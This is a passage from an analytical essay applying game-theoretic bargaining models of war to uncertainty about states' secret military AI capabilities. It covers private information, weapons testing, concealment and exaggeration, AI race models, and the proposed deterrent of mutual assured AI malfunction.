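| Has only a defence | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Has neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |

Peace gives each side half the prize, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. In the only equilibrium, states that can attack start wars and other states do not, although a state with only a defence also expects, on average, to do better from war than from peace. It is optimistic because it would do well against an attacker, but an attacker will start the war anyway. Its own decision matters only when the enemy is not going to attack, and then its chance of winning is just 0.5, so peace is better for it. Two states that each have only a defence are therefore both optimistic and stay at peace. A state that can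 attack goes to war with a state that has neither an attack nor a defence, although the second state is pessimistic. Mutual optimism is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for war.

In a second example, war can occur even though no state is optimistic. Two of the three types win with probability 0.65 against the third, vulnerable type, and all other contests are even. If war costs 0.1, the two stronger types expect an average of only 0.45 from it, and one equilibrium is peaceful. But if a state of either stronger type expects every enemy except a vulnerable one to attack, its own choice matters only when the enemy is vulnerable. War against that enemy is worth 0.55, so the state attacks too. The chance of war in this second equilibrium is 8/9.

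Fey and Ramsay prove two general results for games in which either side can start a war and the peace terms do not depend on what the sides do. First, some risk of war is unavoidable if and only if at least one side might be optimistic. Second, whenever war is possible, it sometimes occurs without mutual optimism. *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* compares war to the light in an office shared by two students, either of whom can switch it on. Some lit offices will have both students in them, but one student is enough to explain the light.

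These results leave out bargaining over terms, which the 2016 paper includes. In its main example, each side's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only that side knows it. A's chance of winning is 0.5 plus a quarter of A's strength minus a quarter of B's, and each side loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. The two sides' expected gains from war exceed the whole prize only if their strengths add up to more than 1.8, as they do in 2 percent of pairs. Yet Fey and Ramsay's solution implies that about 75 percent of pairs fight. If A's strength were public, A's best offer would lead to war only 20 percent of the time. When A's strength is hidden, a strong A tries to prove it by demanding more than a weaker A would risk demanding, and B often refuses.

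The size of this effect depends on the example and on the assumption that B reads an unexpectedly harsh demand as a sign of strength. But the effect matters for the hypothesis about AI because it means secrecy on both sides can be much more dangerous than secrecy on one, even when the two sides' beliefs rarely rule out a deal. Neither camp in the dispute denies that hidden strength can cause war. Fey and Ramsay's results weaken historical arguments that treat both governments' confidence of winning as enough to explain why a war began.

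### Mixed motives in 1914

The start of the First World War is the standard example of both sides expecting to win. Fey and Ramsay suggest that a commitment problem, caused by the expected growth of Russian power, could explain it instead. They quote the German chief of staff, Moltke, who saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still come out of one fairly well.

Debs, in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, defends the older explanation. When Russia ordered general mobilisation, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. If the order had shown that Russia had good reason to expect victory, the Germans should have been alarmed. Debs argues that a state may attack because it has favourable information about the balance of power or because it is highly resolved, and its enemy cannot tell which. Russian officials arguably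 doubted that they would win but preferred war anyway. Public predictions of a quick victory did not prove that leaders expected one, since leaders have political reasons to make such predictions whatever they believe. German and French leaders could also welcome the enemy's decision because it justified their own plans.

Suppose, in the targeting example, that each side has an even chance of being so resolved that it would fight regardless of its evidence. B's readiness to fight then lowers A's estimate only from 0.9 to 0.86, and A's readiness raises B's only from 0.2 to 0.3. The disagreement multiplied by the system's effect is still 0.22, more than the total cost of 0.2, so no settlement would satisfy both sides if they began with these estimates and costs.

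The 2007 theorem already allows each side's costs to be private, so hidden resolve does not refute it. For hidden resolve to lead to war, one of the theorem's conditions must also fail, most plausibly the condition that either side can get a settlement by asking for one. Debs's reading of 1914 also depends on what Russian officials privately believed, which is harder to establish than that they mobilised.

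Debs's later paper, *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (2024), models wars between very unequal states, where it is harder to see how both could be hopeful. In the model, they can both see a path to victory because the strong state's hopes depend on capability and the weak state's on resolve. The strong state hopes that the weak one will collapse in the first battle, which would make later concessions unnecessary. The weak state hopes to survive that battle and then find that its enemy lacks the resolve to go on. Debs applies the model to the Pacific War of 1941–1945.

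### Not knowing what the enemy knows

Governments may also be unsure what their enemy knows about them. Chadefaux's *What the Enemy Knows* shows that this uncertainty can cause war even when each side knows the other's capabilities, because those capabilities are not common knowledge. In an extension of the model with two rounds of bargaining and infinitely many possible types of one state, no peaceful equilibrium exists.

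A small example shows how this could happen. As before, A beats a weak B with probability 0.7 and a strong B with probability 0.4, and war costs each side 0.1. This time B makes the demand. B is weak, and A may have learned this from a spy. Without a spy, A thinks B is strong with probability 0.8, expects 0.36 from war, and will let B have up to 0.64. With a spy, A knows B is weak, expects 0.6 from war, and will let B have only up to 0.4.

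A weak B can safely ask for 0.4, or it can bluff by asking for the 0.64 that a strong B would demand. Bluffing is the better choice if B puts the chance that A has a spy below about 55 percent. If A does have a spy, it refuses the demand and they fight, even though both sides know that B is weak and that A would win with probability 0.7. They fight because B does not know that A knows this. A could try to tell B, but an A without a spy would gain by making the same claim, and offering proof might expose the source.

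### Which assumptions fit a contest over secret AI

A dispute involving secret military AI would violate most of the conditions of the 2007 theorem. Either side could attack without the other's consent, and a state under attack could not stop the attack by asking for talks. The settlement terms a state gets depend partly on how it behaves in the crisis. A ground offensive by drones would be common knowledge, but a cyber operation might go unnoticed for some time, and a government cannot draw conclusions from an enemy decision it has not detected. It is also doubtful that the two sides would share a common prior about systems with little record in battle.

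Models in which either side can start a war fit AI-enabled military power better, because both rivals would have secrets and the quality of each side's AI would affect the other's chance of winning. Fey and Ramsay's results imply that the danger would then begin when one government had private reason to be confident in its own systems, such as an excellent trial, even if its rival had none. An analyst who looked only for confidence on both sides would miss some dangerous cases.

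A state's readiness to fight reveals more about its AI when there are fewer other explanations for that readiness. Standing firm reveals little if the government would fight for its survival at almost any odds. A rival has more reason to suspect a new capability when a government becomes bolder over a minor dispute and the stakes have not changed.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* links the risk of war to the lack of common knowledge of relative strength. Spies can tell a state about its rival's AI, but if the espionage is secret, the rival does not know what they have learned. The rival may then keep bluffing about a system that its enemy already understands, as B did in the example above. The spying state would reduce this danger only if it could let the rival know what it had learned.

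## When states do not know how well their own AI weapons will work

In the examples so far, at least one government knew something useful about its weapons or its enemy's. When an AI system has never been used in a war, both governments may still know little about how well it will work in one. Suppose A has a system that coordinates drone attacks. A wins with probability 0.75 if the system works as well in war as on the test range, and with probability 0.25 if it does not. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

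If A knows whether the system will work and B does not, A has private information, and the models of hidden strength apply. But A may not know either. This is self-uncertainty, a state's ignorance of how well its own forces or weapons will perform. If both governments give the system an even chance of working, both expect A to win with probability 0.5, and both would rather settle on any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 than fight. They can settle because their estimates match, even though neither knows who would win.

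The two governments may instead see the same evidence and read it differently. Suppose both know that the system succeeded in 90 of 100 trials. A's planners expect war to resemble the trials and put the chance that the system will work at 0.8. B's planners expect jamming to defeat it and put the chance at 0.3. A then thinks it would win with probability 0.65, and B thinks A would win with probability 0.4. After costs, A will accept no less than 0.55 of the province and B no less than 0.5. These shares add up to 1.05, so no division satisfies both. In the earlier condition, the disagreement of 0.5 multiplied by the system's effect of 0.5 is 0.25, which exceeds the total cost of war of 0.2.

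Sharing the test data does not help, because both sides already have it. More trials of the same kind would not help much either. A hundred trials already put the success rate on the test range between about 83 and 94 percent, and the two sides disagree about whether the test range resembles a battlefield. The reasoning in Fey and Ramsay's dice game also does not apply. In that game, an enemy's readiness to fight revealed that it had seen something, but in this case A knows what B has seen and thinks B has misjudged it.

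A different kind of trial could reduce the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose they agree that a trial under heavy jamming would succeed 90 percent of the time if the system would work in war and 20 percent of the time if it would not. A success would raise A's estimate to 0.95 and B's to 0.66. A failure would lower them to 0.33 and 0.05. Either result would bring the estimates close enough to make a settlement possible. The trial would not have this effect if B believed that A had used weak jammers.

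### Differing priors

This example drops the common prior on which Fearon's argument depends. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam 2004) also drops it. In its model, two nations bargain during a war in which the advantage shifts at random from battle to battle, and they start with different beliefs about which of them would win if they fought to the end. In the model, later disputes are less likely to lead to war after a long war than after a short one.

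Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that this kind of explanation is close to a tautology, because a theorist who is free to choose the prior beliefs can account for any war by choosing ones that rule out a settlement. They also ask what a prior could be if it does not come from education, culture or experience, all of which count as information.

They argue that a common prior allows more disagreement than Smith and Stam suppose. In their example, two states, A and B, watch a new weapon being used in someone else's war. There are six equally likely accounts of how a war between A and B would go, and A wins in accounts 1 and 2. A's staff has narrowed the possibilities to accounts 2, 5 and 6, and B's staff to 2, 3 and 5, so both give A a one-in-three chance of winning. Both then learn that account 3 is false. A's estimate stays at one third but B's rises to one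 half, so two rational governments that had agreed now disagree after learning the same fact.

Private information causes this disagreement, because each staff's background lets it rule out different accounts. If the two staffs explained their reasoning in full, only accounts 2 and 5 would remain, and both staffs would give A an even chance. Governments with different priors could explain everything and still disagree. Rivals seldom explain themselves so fully, so the two situations are hard to tell apart. However, Jonathan Kirshner, a critic of the bargaining approach, notes that experts with the same facts often disagree about who will win.

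Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, reply that their approach is useful for studying how rational opponents settle such disagreements by fighting. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Fey and Ramsay prove in their 2007 paper that every finite game between rational states with different priors has an equivalent game in which the states share a prior but make errors in processing information, and vice versa. The states have the same incentives in both versions, so an observer could not tell from their choices which version they were in. Fey and Ramsay call the choice between the two largely a matter of taste, but they prefer the version with errors because it offers some explanation of where the disagreement comes from.

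*A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) describes one such error. Suppose each state is equally likely to have resources of 1 or 0, and the winner of a war takes everything, minus a cost of 0.05. A rich state beats another rich state half the time and a poor one 90 percent of the time. If it reasons correctly, it expects 0.915 from war and prefers to keep the 1 it has. But if it multiplies its average chance of winning, 0.7, by the average prize, 1.45, it expects 1.015 and prefers war. It overlooks that the enemies with the most to take are also the hardest to beat. This error arises only when the prize grows with the enemy's strength, so a state would not make it in a dispute over a fixed prize, such as a province.

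The charge of tautology is much weaker if a theory predicts when disagreements will be large and when they will fade. *Learning When to Fight* (Tchaouchev 2025) does this for new weapons. Armed forces often adopt a technology before anyone has used it in battle, so each has to judge it alone, and they reach different conclusions because their needs, technical skill and luck differ. They may also plan to use it differently. Before 1940, French commanders seem to have known that German ideas about tanks were changing, but they treated their own tanks as support for infantry and expected German armour to be slower than it was. Once a weapon has proved itself in a prominent battle, everyone has the same evidence and the disagreement should shrink.

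Tchaouchev's test case is the fall of Constantinople in 1453, when Ottoman cannon breached fortifications then considered the most sophisticated in Europe. Detailed news reached nearby places first. In a dataset of 357 sieges in Western and Central Europe between 1443 and 1463, places one standard deviation closer to the city in transport costs averaged about one fewer siege in the decade after it fell. Cannon favoured attackers, so a theory that links war to offensive advantage would predict more sieges. Tchaouchev argues that defenders who learned what cannon could do were more willing to surrender. Tchaouchev treats the earlier disagreement about cannon as the result of private assessments, but differing priors could have produced the same pattern. Cannon also changed slowly, whereas an update can alter an AI system soon after its first battle.

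### Why trials are a poor guide to war

Two governments can have grounds for opposite conclusions about the same weapon, as reports on the American company Anduril's Altius drones show. OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, reports that Altius-600M attack drones hit every target in live-fire tests at sea. But according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*, soldiers in Ukraine's security service found that Altius drones crashed and missed their targets, and Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024. razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* attributes the failures to Russian electronic warfare and adds that the drones often lost communications. Anduril says the drones struck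 a significant number of Russian targets.

A planner in Taipei could cite the drones' perfect test score, while a planner in Beijing could cite their performance in Ukraine. Neither could tell from the score whether Anduril has fixed the drones or whether the tests were easier than combat there.

Enemy countermeasures are one reason weapons perform differently in battle than in tests. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that another Anduril drone, the Ghost, struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation. Testers can imitate known jammers, but an enemy can study a weapon once it reaches the battlefield and build new jammers.

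Failures in tests are also hard to interpret. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) lists drone crashes, a loss of control over unmanned boats and a fire that an anti-drone system started. An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that the incidents it had documented were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that the company pushes its systems to the limit to improve them. Harder testing tends to produce more failures, so a rival who only counted failures could underrate the better weapon. Some of the reported problems, including engine damage to an unmanned jet, were mechanical and reveal little about the AI.

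Realistic trials of large AI-enabled operations are scarce. In the test resources chapter of its *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, the Pentagon's independent operational testing office (DOT&E) identifies gaps in the ability to test long-range, networked kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes comprehensive testing as difficult for many AI components and the necessary methods and tools as still emerging.

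Prior beliefs count for more when there are few realistic trials. Suppose A initially expects a success rate of 50 percent and gives that estimate the weight of two trials, while B expects 20 percent and gives that estimate the weight of five. After five successes in five realistic trials, A expects 86 percent and B expects 60 percent. After 50 successes in 50 trials, A expects 98 percent and B expects 93 percent.

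Design changes can also make old test data unusable. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in February 2025, on its *test and evaluation* page, that the Air Force could not use data from hundreds of hours of flights in prototype T-7A training aircraft to judge the aircraft's effectiveness, because the design had changed so much. Developers can change software far more often than an airframe, so a military may go to war with a version of an AI system that has had very little testing.

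The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has also found weaknesses in how the Pentagon tests weapons of every kind. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes a GAO report which found that Pentagon policies did not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reviews a May 2025 order to cut the operational test office's civilian staff and drop functions that the law does not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports GAO's warning that the drive to field weapons quickly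 could outpace independent testing.

Some weapons do perform in war as their designers planned. The United States dropped 14 GBU-57 bombs on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, in the weapon's first publicly reported combat use, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that they guided accurately and functioned as intended. But the GBU-57 is a conventional guided bomb, and its targets were fixed, buried facilities. A drone that must find its own targets while an enemy jams it depends on many more conditions that a test may fail to reproduce.

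### Leaders who learn less than their agencies

Even good test results may not reach the people who decide on war. *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis 2021), a preliminary draft, models a leader who depends on an agency for information about the leader's own forces. The model assumes that the enemy knows everything. Davis calls this assumption implausible, but it isolates the effect of the leader's ignorance.

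Suppose A's forces are strong, middling or hopeless, and would win a war with probability 0.75, 0.5 or 0. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so B will settle for 0.15 if A is strong and 0.4 if A is middling. A's agency values victory 1.5 times as much as the leader does. If A is middling, war is worth 0.65 to the agency and a settlement on accurate terms is worth 0.6, so the agency reports that A is strong. If A is hopeless, the agency tells the truth, because it does not want to lose a war.

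The leader knows about this bias, and so can conclude from a report of strength only that A is not hopeless. If A is equally likely to be strong or middling, offering B 0.15 is worth 0.625 to the leader on average, and offering 0.4 is worth 0.6. The leader therefore offers 0.15, which leads to war whenever A is middling. Honest reporting and peace are possible if the agency shares the leader's preferences.

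An independent test office could serve as Davis's unbiased agency, so the cuts that GAO describes could affect the risk of war as well as the quality of weapons. Assessments from elsewhere may be biased because, according to Tchaouchev, military services have often slanted their assessments of new technology to protect their budgets and prestige. A service that wants to keep a programme alive may praise even a hopeless system, and the leader would then miss the one honest warning that Davis's agency provides. The best-known recent case of a government misinformed about its own military is Russia in 2022.

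### The cost of finding out

Governments can reduce uncertainty about their own weapons by running secret exercises or tests, or by trying the weapons in a proxy war. In *Learning When to Fight* (not Tchaouchev's paper with the same main title), Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) study what happens when a state can pay to learn its own strength before bargaining with a rival. The rival sees neither the result nor whether the state has paid.

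Suppose B has the untested system this time, and A makes a single offer. B's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65, and war costs each side 0.1. On average, B expects 0.4 from war. The model then gives these results:

| B's cost of learning | How often B learns | A's offer to B | Risk of war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | Always | 0.45 | 33% |
| 0.03 | About 90% of the time | 0.42 | 40% |
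| 0.04 | Never | 0.40 | 0% |

When learning costs little, A knows that B is informed and offers slightly more than 0.4, because a strong B would refuse 0.4. When learning costs 0.03, B may be ignorant, and an ignorant B would accept 0.4, so A lowers its offer. But B usually learns, and an informed B is more likely to refuse the lower offer. When learning costs 0.04, the information can't be worth the cost, so B stays ignorant and accepts 0.4.

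A's offer to a B that does not know its own strength also gives B the strongest reason to find out. An offer of exactly 0.4 leaves B indifferent between peace and war, so any news about its strength would change its decision. Shared ignorance therefore prevents war only as long as learning is hard enough.

Greater uncertainty can also lead to war in another way. If B's chance of winning could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, A would have to concede too much to satisfy every strong B, and its best offer to an informed B is only 0.3. An ignorant B would refuse this offer because it expects 0.4 from war. A may therefore start a war by accident if it makes an ignorant B the offer meant for an informed one. In this example, war already follows 67 percent of the time when learning is easy, and the risk is only about one percentage point higher when learning is moderately hard.

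According to these results, better testing does not always make peace more likely. In the table, a simulator that cut the cost of learning from 0.04 to 0.03 would raise the risk of war from zero to 40 percent, and a further cut to 0.01 would lower it to 33 percent. Gibilisco and colleagues do not estimate these costs for real weapons, and in their model only one side can learn. They also find that more initial doubt about relative power alone never makes war less likely, though more doubt can do so when it is at least partly about a state's own costs of fighting.

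### Whether shared doubt makes states cautious

In the bargaining model, shared doubt about an AI system does not make two governments more wary of fighting. If both give A's drone system an even chance of working, war is worth exactly what it would be if they knew for certain that A's chance of winning was 0.5. The bargaining range is 0.2 wide in both cases.

Doubt does matter if leaders dislike odds they cannot estimate, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion. In an extreme form, each government judges war by the worst plausible case. A assumes that its system will fail and expects 0.15 from war. B assumes that A's system will work and also expects 0.15. Both then prefer any share for A between 0.15 and 0.85 to war, so the bargaining range is 0.7 wide. If each government assumed the best case instead, each would demand 0.65 and no settlement would be possible. The overconfidence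 found in some wargame experiments pushes governments toward the best-case assumption.

Such caution also gives A a reason to keep B in doubt. If A secretly tested the system under realistic jamming and found that it failed, B, assuming the worst, would still let A have up to 0.85 of the province.

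## What rivals can see of each other's military AI, and why they hide or exaggerate it

The less of a country's military AI its rivals can observe from outside, the more private information it creates. Some parts are as easy to see as a factory, but others leave almost no trace.

### From data centres to command posts

Data centres are the easiest part of a rival's military AI to see. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that those used for the most advanced AI are so large and give off so much heat that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Analysts can estimate how much computing such a building can do, but not what the computing is for. In Gan's economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a developer divides its chips among serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. It could double the share used to build stronger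 models, from 25 to 50 percent, without buying a chip. Analysts can also overestimate a rival. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service.

Better algorithms can make chip counts misleading too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less and needed much less hardware than leading American models. According to a report that AI Frontiers quotes, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model surprised them.

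Anyone can test a model once its developer offers it to the public. If the developer also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can run it and study it closely. But tests of public models show only the minimum a country has, because developers keep stronger models to themselves. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026), summarising a report by Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, says that internal models at the two American companies are advancing so fast that many employees doubt the companies can release them safely. Mills's report draws on more than two dozen sources. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), developers have no standard procedure for reporting on models they use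 internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says that the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear, so an internal system can escape the rules altogether.

Even a model that outsiders can test may be hard to judge. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, point out that a model may solve a task only when it has enough computing power to reason for longer. A rival that tested the model with little computing power could therefore underestimate what a state with many chips would get from it.

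Outsiders see very little of the data that armed forces use to train AI, such as radar recordings or drone footage. They can count the drones and examine the wreckage of any that crash. When China paraded uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines in Beijing in September 2025, foreign analysts could see their size and shape, but not how well they would find a target without human help. Exercises may show how many operators a state has and what they practise, but not how they would cope if an enemy jammed their equipment.

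The integration of AI into command is probably the hardest thing for rivals to see, and it may matter most. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, who often called adoption by armed forces the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. If so, a rival could count every data centre correctly and still misjudge the military balance.

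Spies can fill some of these gaps, but probably not equally for both sides. AI Frontiers describes security at even the largest American laboratories as lax and says Chinese ones are probably much harder to infiltrate. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney expects China to follow technical progress in American projects closely. However, many influential people in China doubt that current kinds of language model will lead to AI far beyond human ability, so Chinese analysts could have accurate reports and still misjudge what they mean. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common moves in the simulations it describes, which is evidence of what players thought states would do rather than of how often real thefts succeed.

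### Reasons to hide and reasons to boast

A state has the strongest reason to hide a capability that its enemy could counter if it knew about it. Suppose A and B dispute a province, and A has found a flaw in the software of B's air defences. A would win a war with probability 0.7 if it could exploit the flaw and 0.5 if it could not. Fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the province's value. B does not suspect the flaw and offers A 0.4 of the province, but A expects 0.6 from war and attacks. If A had told B about the flaw, B would have repaired it and offered 0.4 again. If B could not repair it, A could safely reveal it, and both would prefer any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8 to war. An enemy could probably counter many AI advantages once it knew about them, because software is quick to change.

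Secrecy can also protect a programme from foreign pressure. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of South Africa, which assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop selling it nuclear fuel, but foreign governments did not realise how far the programme had come and responded only moderately. A state with a weak system also has reason to hide its weakness, since a rival that knew would concede less.

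Exaggeration can deter an attack or win concessions, but it can also provoke the rival to arm. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States quickly built up its own. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Some exaggeration is for a domestic audience. A military service may overstate what its own AI will do, or what the enemy's already does, to get a larger budget.

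A state may also have an ally in mind when it decides what to reveal. Feng (2025), in the undergraduate thesis *How does uncertainty over a critical asset*, models a crisis over Taiwan, whose chip industry is vital to AI. In the model, war becomes more likely if only Taiwan knows how much AI will change the future balance of power. Taiwan then rejects low offers from China and sends no cooperative signals to the United States, in the hope of drawing it into the war.

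Recent evidence is stronger for withholding than for deception. American companies keep some models private, but the reported reasons have little to do with misleading China about military strength. They include safety and preventing distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest models private partly to prevent distillation, and to sell cheaper models distilled from them. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected them to release such models. Withholding models for these reasons leaves a Chinese analyst just as uninformed as withholding them to mislead China would.

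The surprise over DeepSeek is weak evidence of Chinese concealment, because American analysts may have been watching the wrong things. AI Frontiers suggests that China might spread false information to look less advanced than it is, and Kreps, in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might see an advantage in secrecy. Both infer this from China's incentives, and neither cites a case. Kreps also expects democracies to be more willing than authoritarian states to test their AI openly. So far commercial practice is partly the reverse, since leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights while American companies hold back their strongest models. But commercial practice is little guide to either country's armed forces. Organisers also choose what to reveal in public displays of military AI, such as the parade in Beijing or the Altius tests in Taiwan.

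### Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

Better information about a rival does not always reduce the danger. In a 2016 model of a race to build powerful AI, summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compared three cases, in which competitors know no one's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise this model to two states developing a powerful but dangerous military technology.

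Each state starts with a capability between 0 and some maximum and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. For each state, its own safe victory is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus a number that measures enmity.

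In the 2016 version, the state with the better performance always wins. If both capabilities are public, the state that is behind cuts its safety until winning would be worth no more to it than losing. The leader then cuts its safety just enough to stay ahead. The leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a gap of 0.8 leads to an 11 percent risk of disaster, and a gap of 0.3 to a 67 percent risk. If each state knows only its own capability, a strong state can keep more safety because it will probably win anyway, and most of the danger comes from races between two weak states.

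The formulas for this version give the following average risks of disaster when enmity is 0.9 and all capabilities up to the maximum are equally likely.

| Maximum capability | Neither state knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |

When the maximum capability is higher, races between two weak states become rare faster than close races do, so the danger is greatest when states know each other's capabilities. States are most careful when they do not even know their own capability, because they cannot tell whether cutting safety would help them.

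In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version of the model, a better performance raises a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee victory. A number they call decisiveness measures how much a lead matters. When decisiveness is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent. As decisiveness falls, states gain less by cutting safety. Close rivals who know each other's capabilities then reduce their safety-cutting the most, so public information becomes safer than private information. In the example they plot, this happens at a decisiveness of 6.

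They illustrate the danger of public information with the space race. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given low priority to speed in the American satellite programme. The launch showed that the Soviets were ahead but within reach, and the United States put up its own satellite four months later. Their example of danger under private information is the missile build-up, though Khrushchev's boast left the Americans misinformed as well as uninformed. These examples illustrate the model but do not test it.

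The disaster in this model is an accident with the technology rather than a war, so the model bears only indirectly on the hypothesis about AI and bargaining, but it shows a possible danger of openness. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a 2025 estimate that the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI. If they are still that close and a small lead would decide the race, learning this could make both less careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests that a leader's confidence may be dangerous too, because a front-runner that knew exactly what superintelligence required might be more willing to race for it.

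Openness looks better when rivals are trying to restrain each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can each choose to limit AI development to the pace of safety research, and they think the results may also apply to the United States and China. Each company sees the other's progress only after a delay. If the safe pace is half the maximum speed and the delay is six months, a company that secretly develops at full speed will gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. When the risk of disaster is in a middle range, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough. When the risk is low, restraint fails however short the delay, and when it is high enough, restraint can survive any delay.

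In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes limiting this delay by barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the model has been available to the public for at least 90 days. Rivals would learn more about each other's progress but would also have more chance to distil the models.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy lets a company build a lead before its rival can respond, so seeing more of a rival's work helps prevent cheating. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state's capability is fixed from the start, so a state that sees more learns only how hard it needs to compete.

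### Sabotage and the problem of observing a rival

A government may also watch a rival's AI project in order to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect states to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by military force, because a state that alone possessed such AI might be able to dominate all others. The prospect of sabotage would discourage states from seeking that advantage.

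The threat works well only if each side can tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. AI Frontiers gives four reasons to doubt that they can. Hardware is an unreliable guide to progress, and a breakthrough could come too fast for intelligence services to follow. The work may be spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying to monitor a project also looks much like spying to steal from it, and could lead to escalation.

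Even fairly good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose that one suspicious project in 20 is close to superintelligence, and that an intelligence service raises the alarm over 90 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Only 32 percent of its alarms will be correct. If a government believes that a rival's dominance would harm it ten times as much as carrying out sabotage and facing the likely retaliation, it will attack whenever it thinks the chance that a project is dangerous is above 10 percent. It will therefore attack after every alarm. About two thirds of its attacks will hit harmless projects, and it will miss a tenth of the dangerous ones. Denials would not help, because the owners of dangerous and harmless projects alike would make them.

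*Refining MAIM* raises the same concern, describing the limits that would trigger sabotage as unclear and impossible to monitor. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article on AI and nuclear deterrence, also questions the assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact limits. American generals, for example, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but have not said how destructive it would have to be. Under MAIM, states would begin with mild sabotage as a warning,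 discuss what they would not tolerate, and gradually add inspections.

This defence of MAIM as a policy is reasonable, but it includes the concession that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. The threat of sabotage also gives a state a new reason to hide its progress, and hiding it makes mistaken attacks more likely. One measure Delaney lists that supporters of MAIM might favour is stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see into each other's projects, but this would also make the projects easier to steal from.

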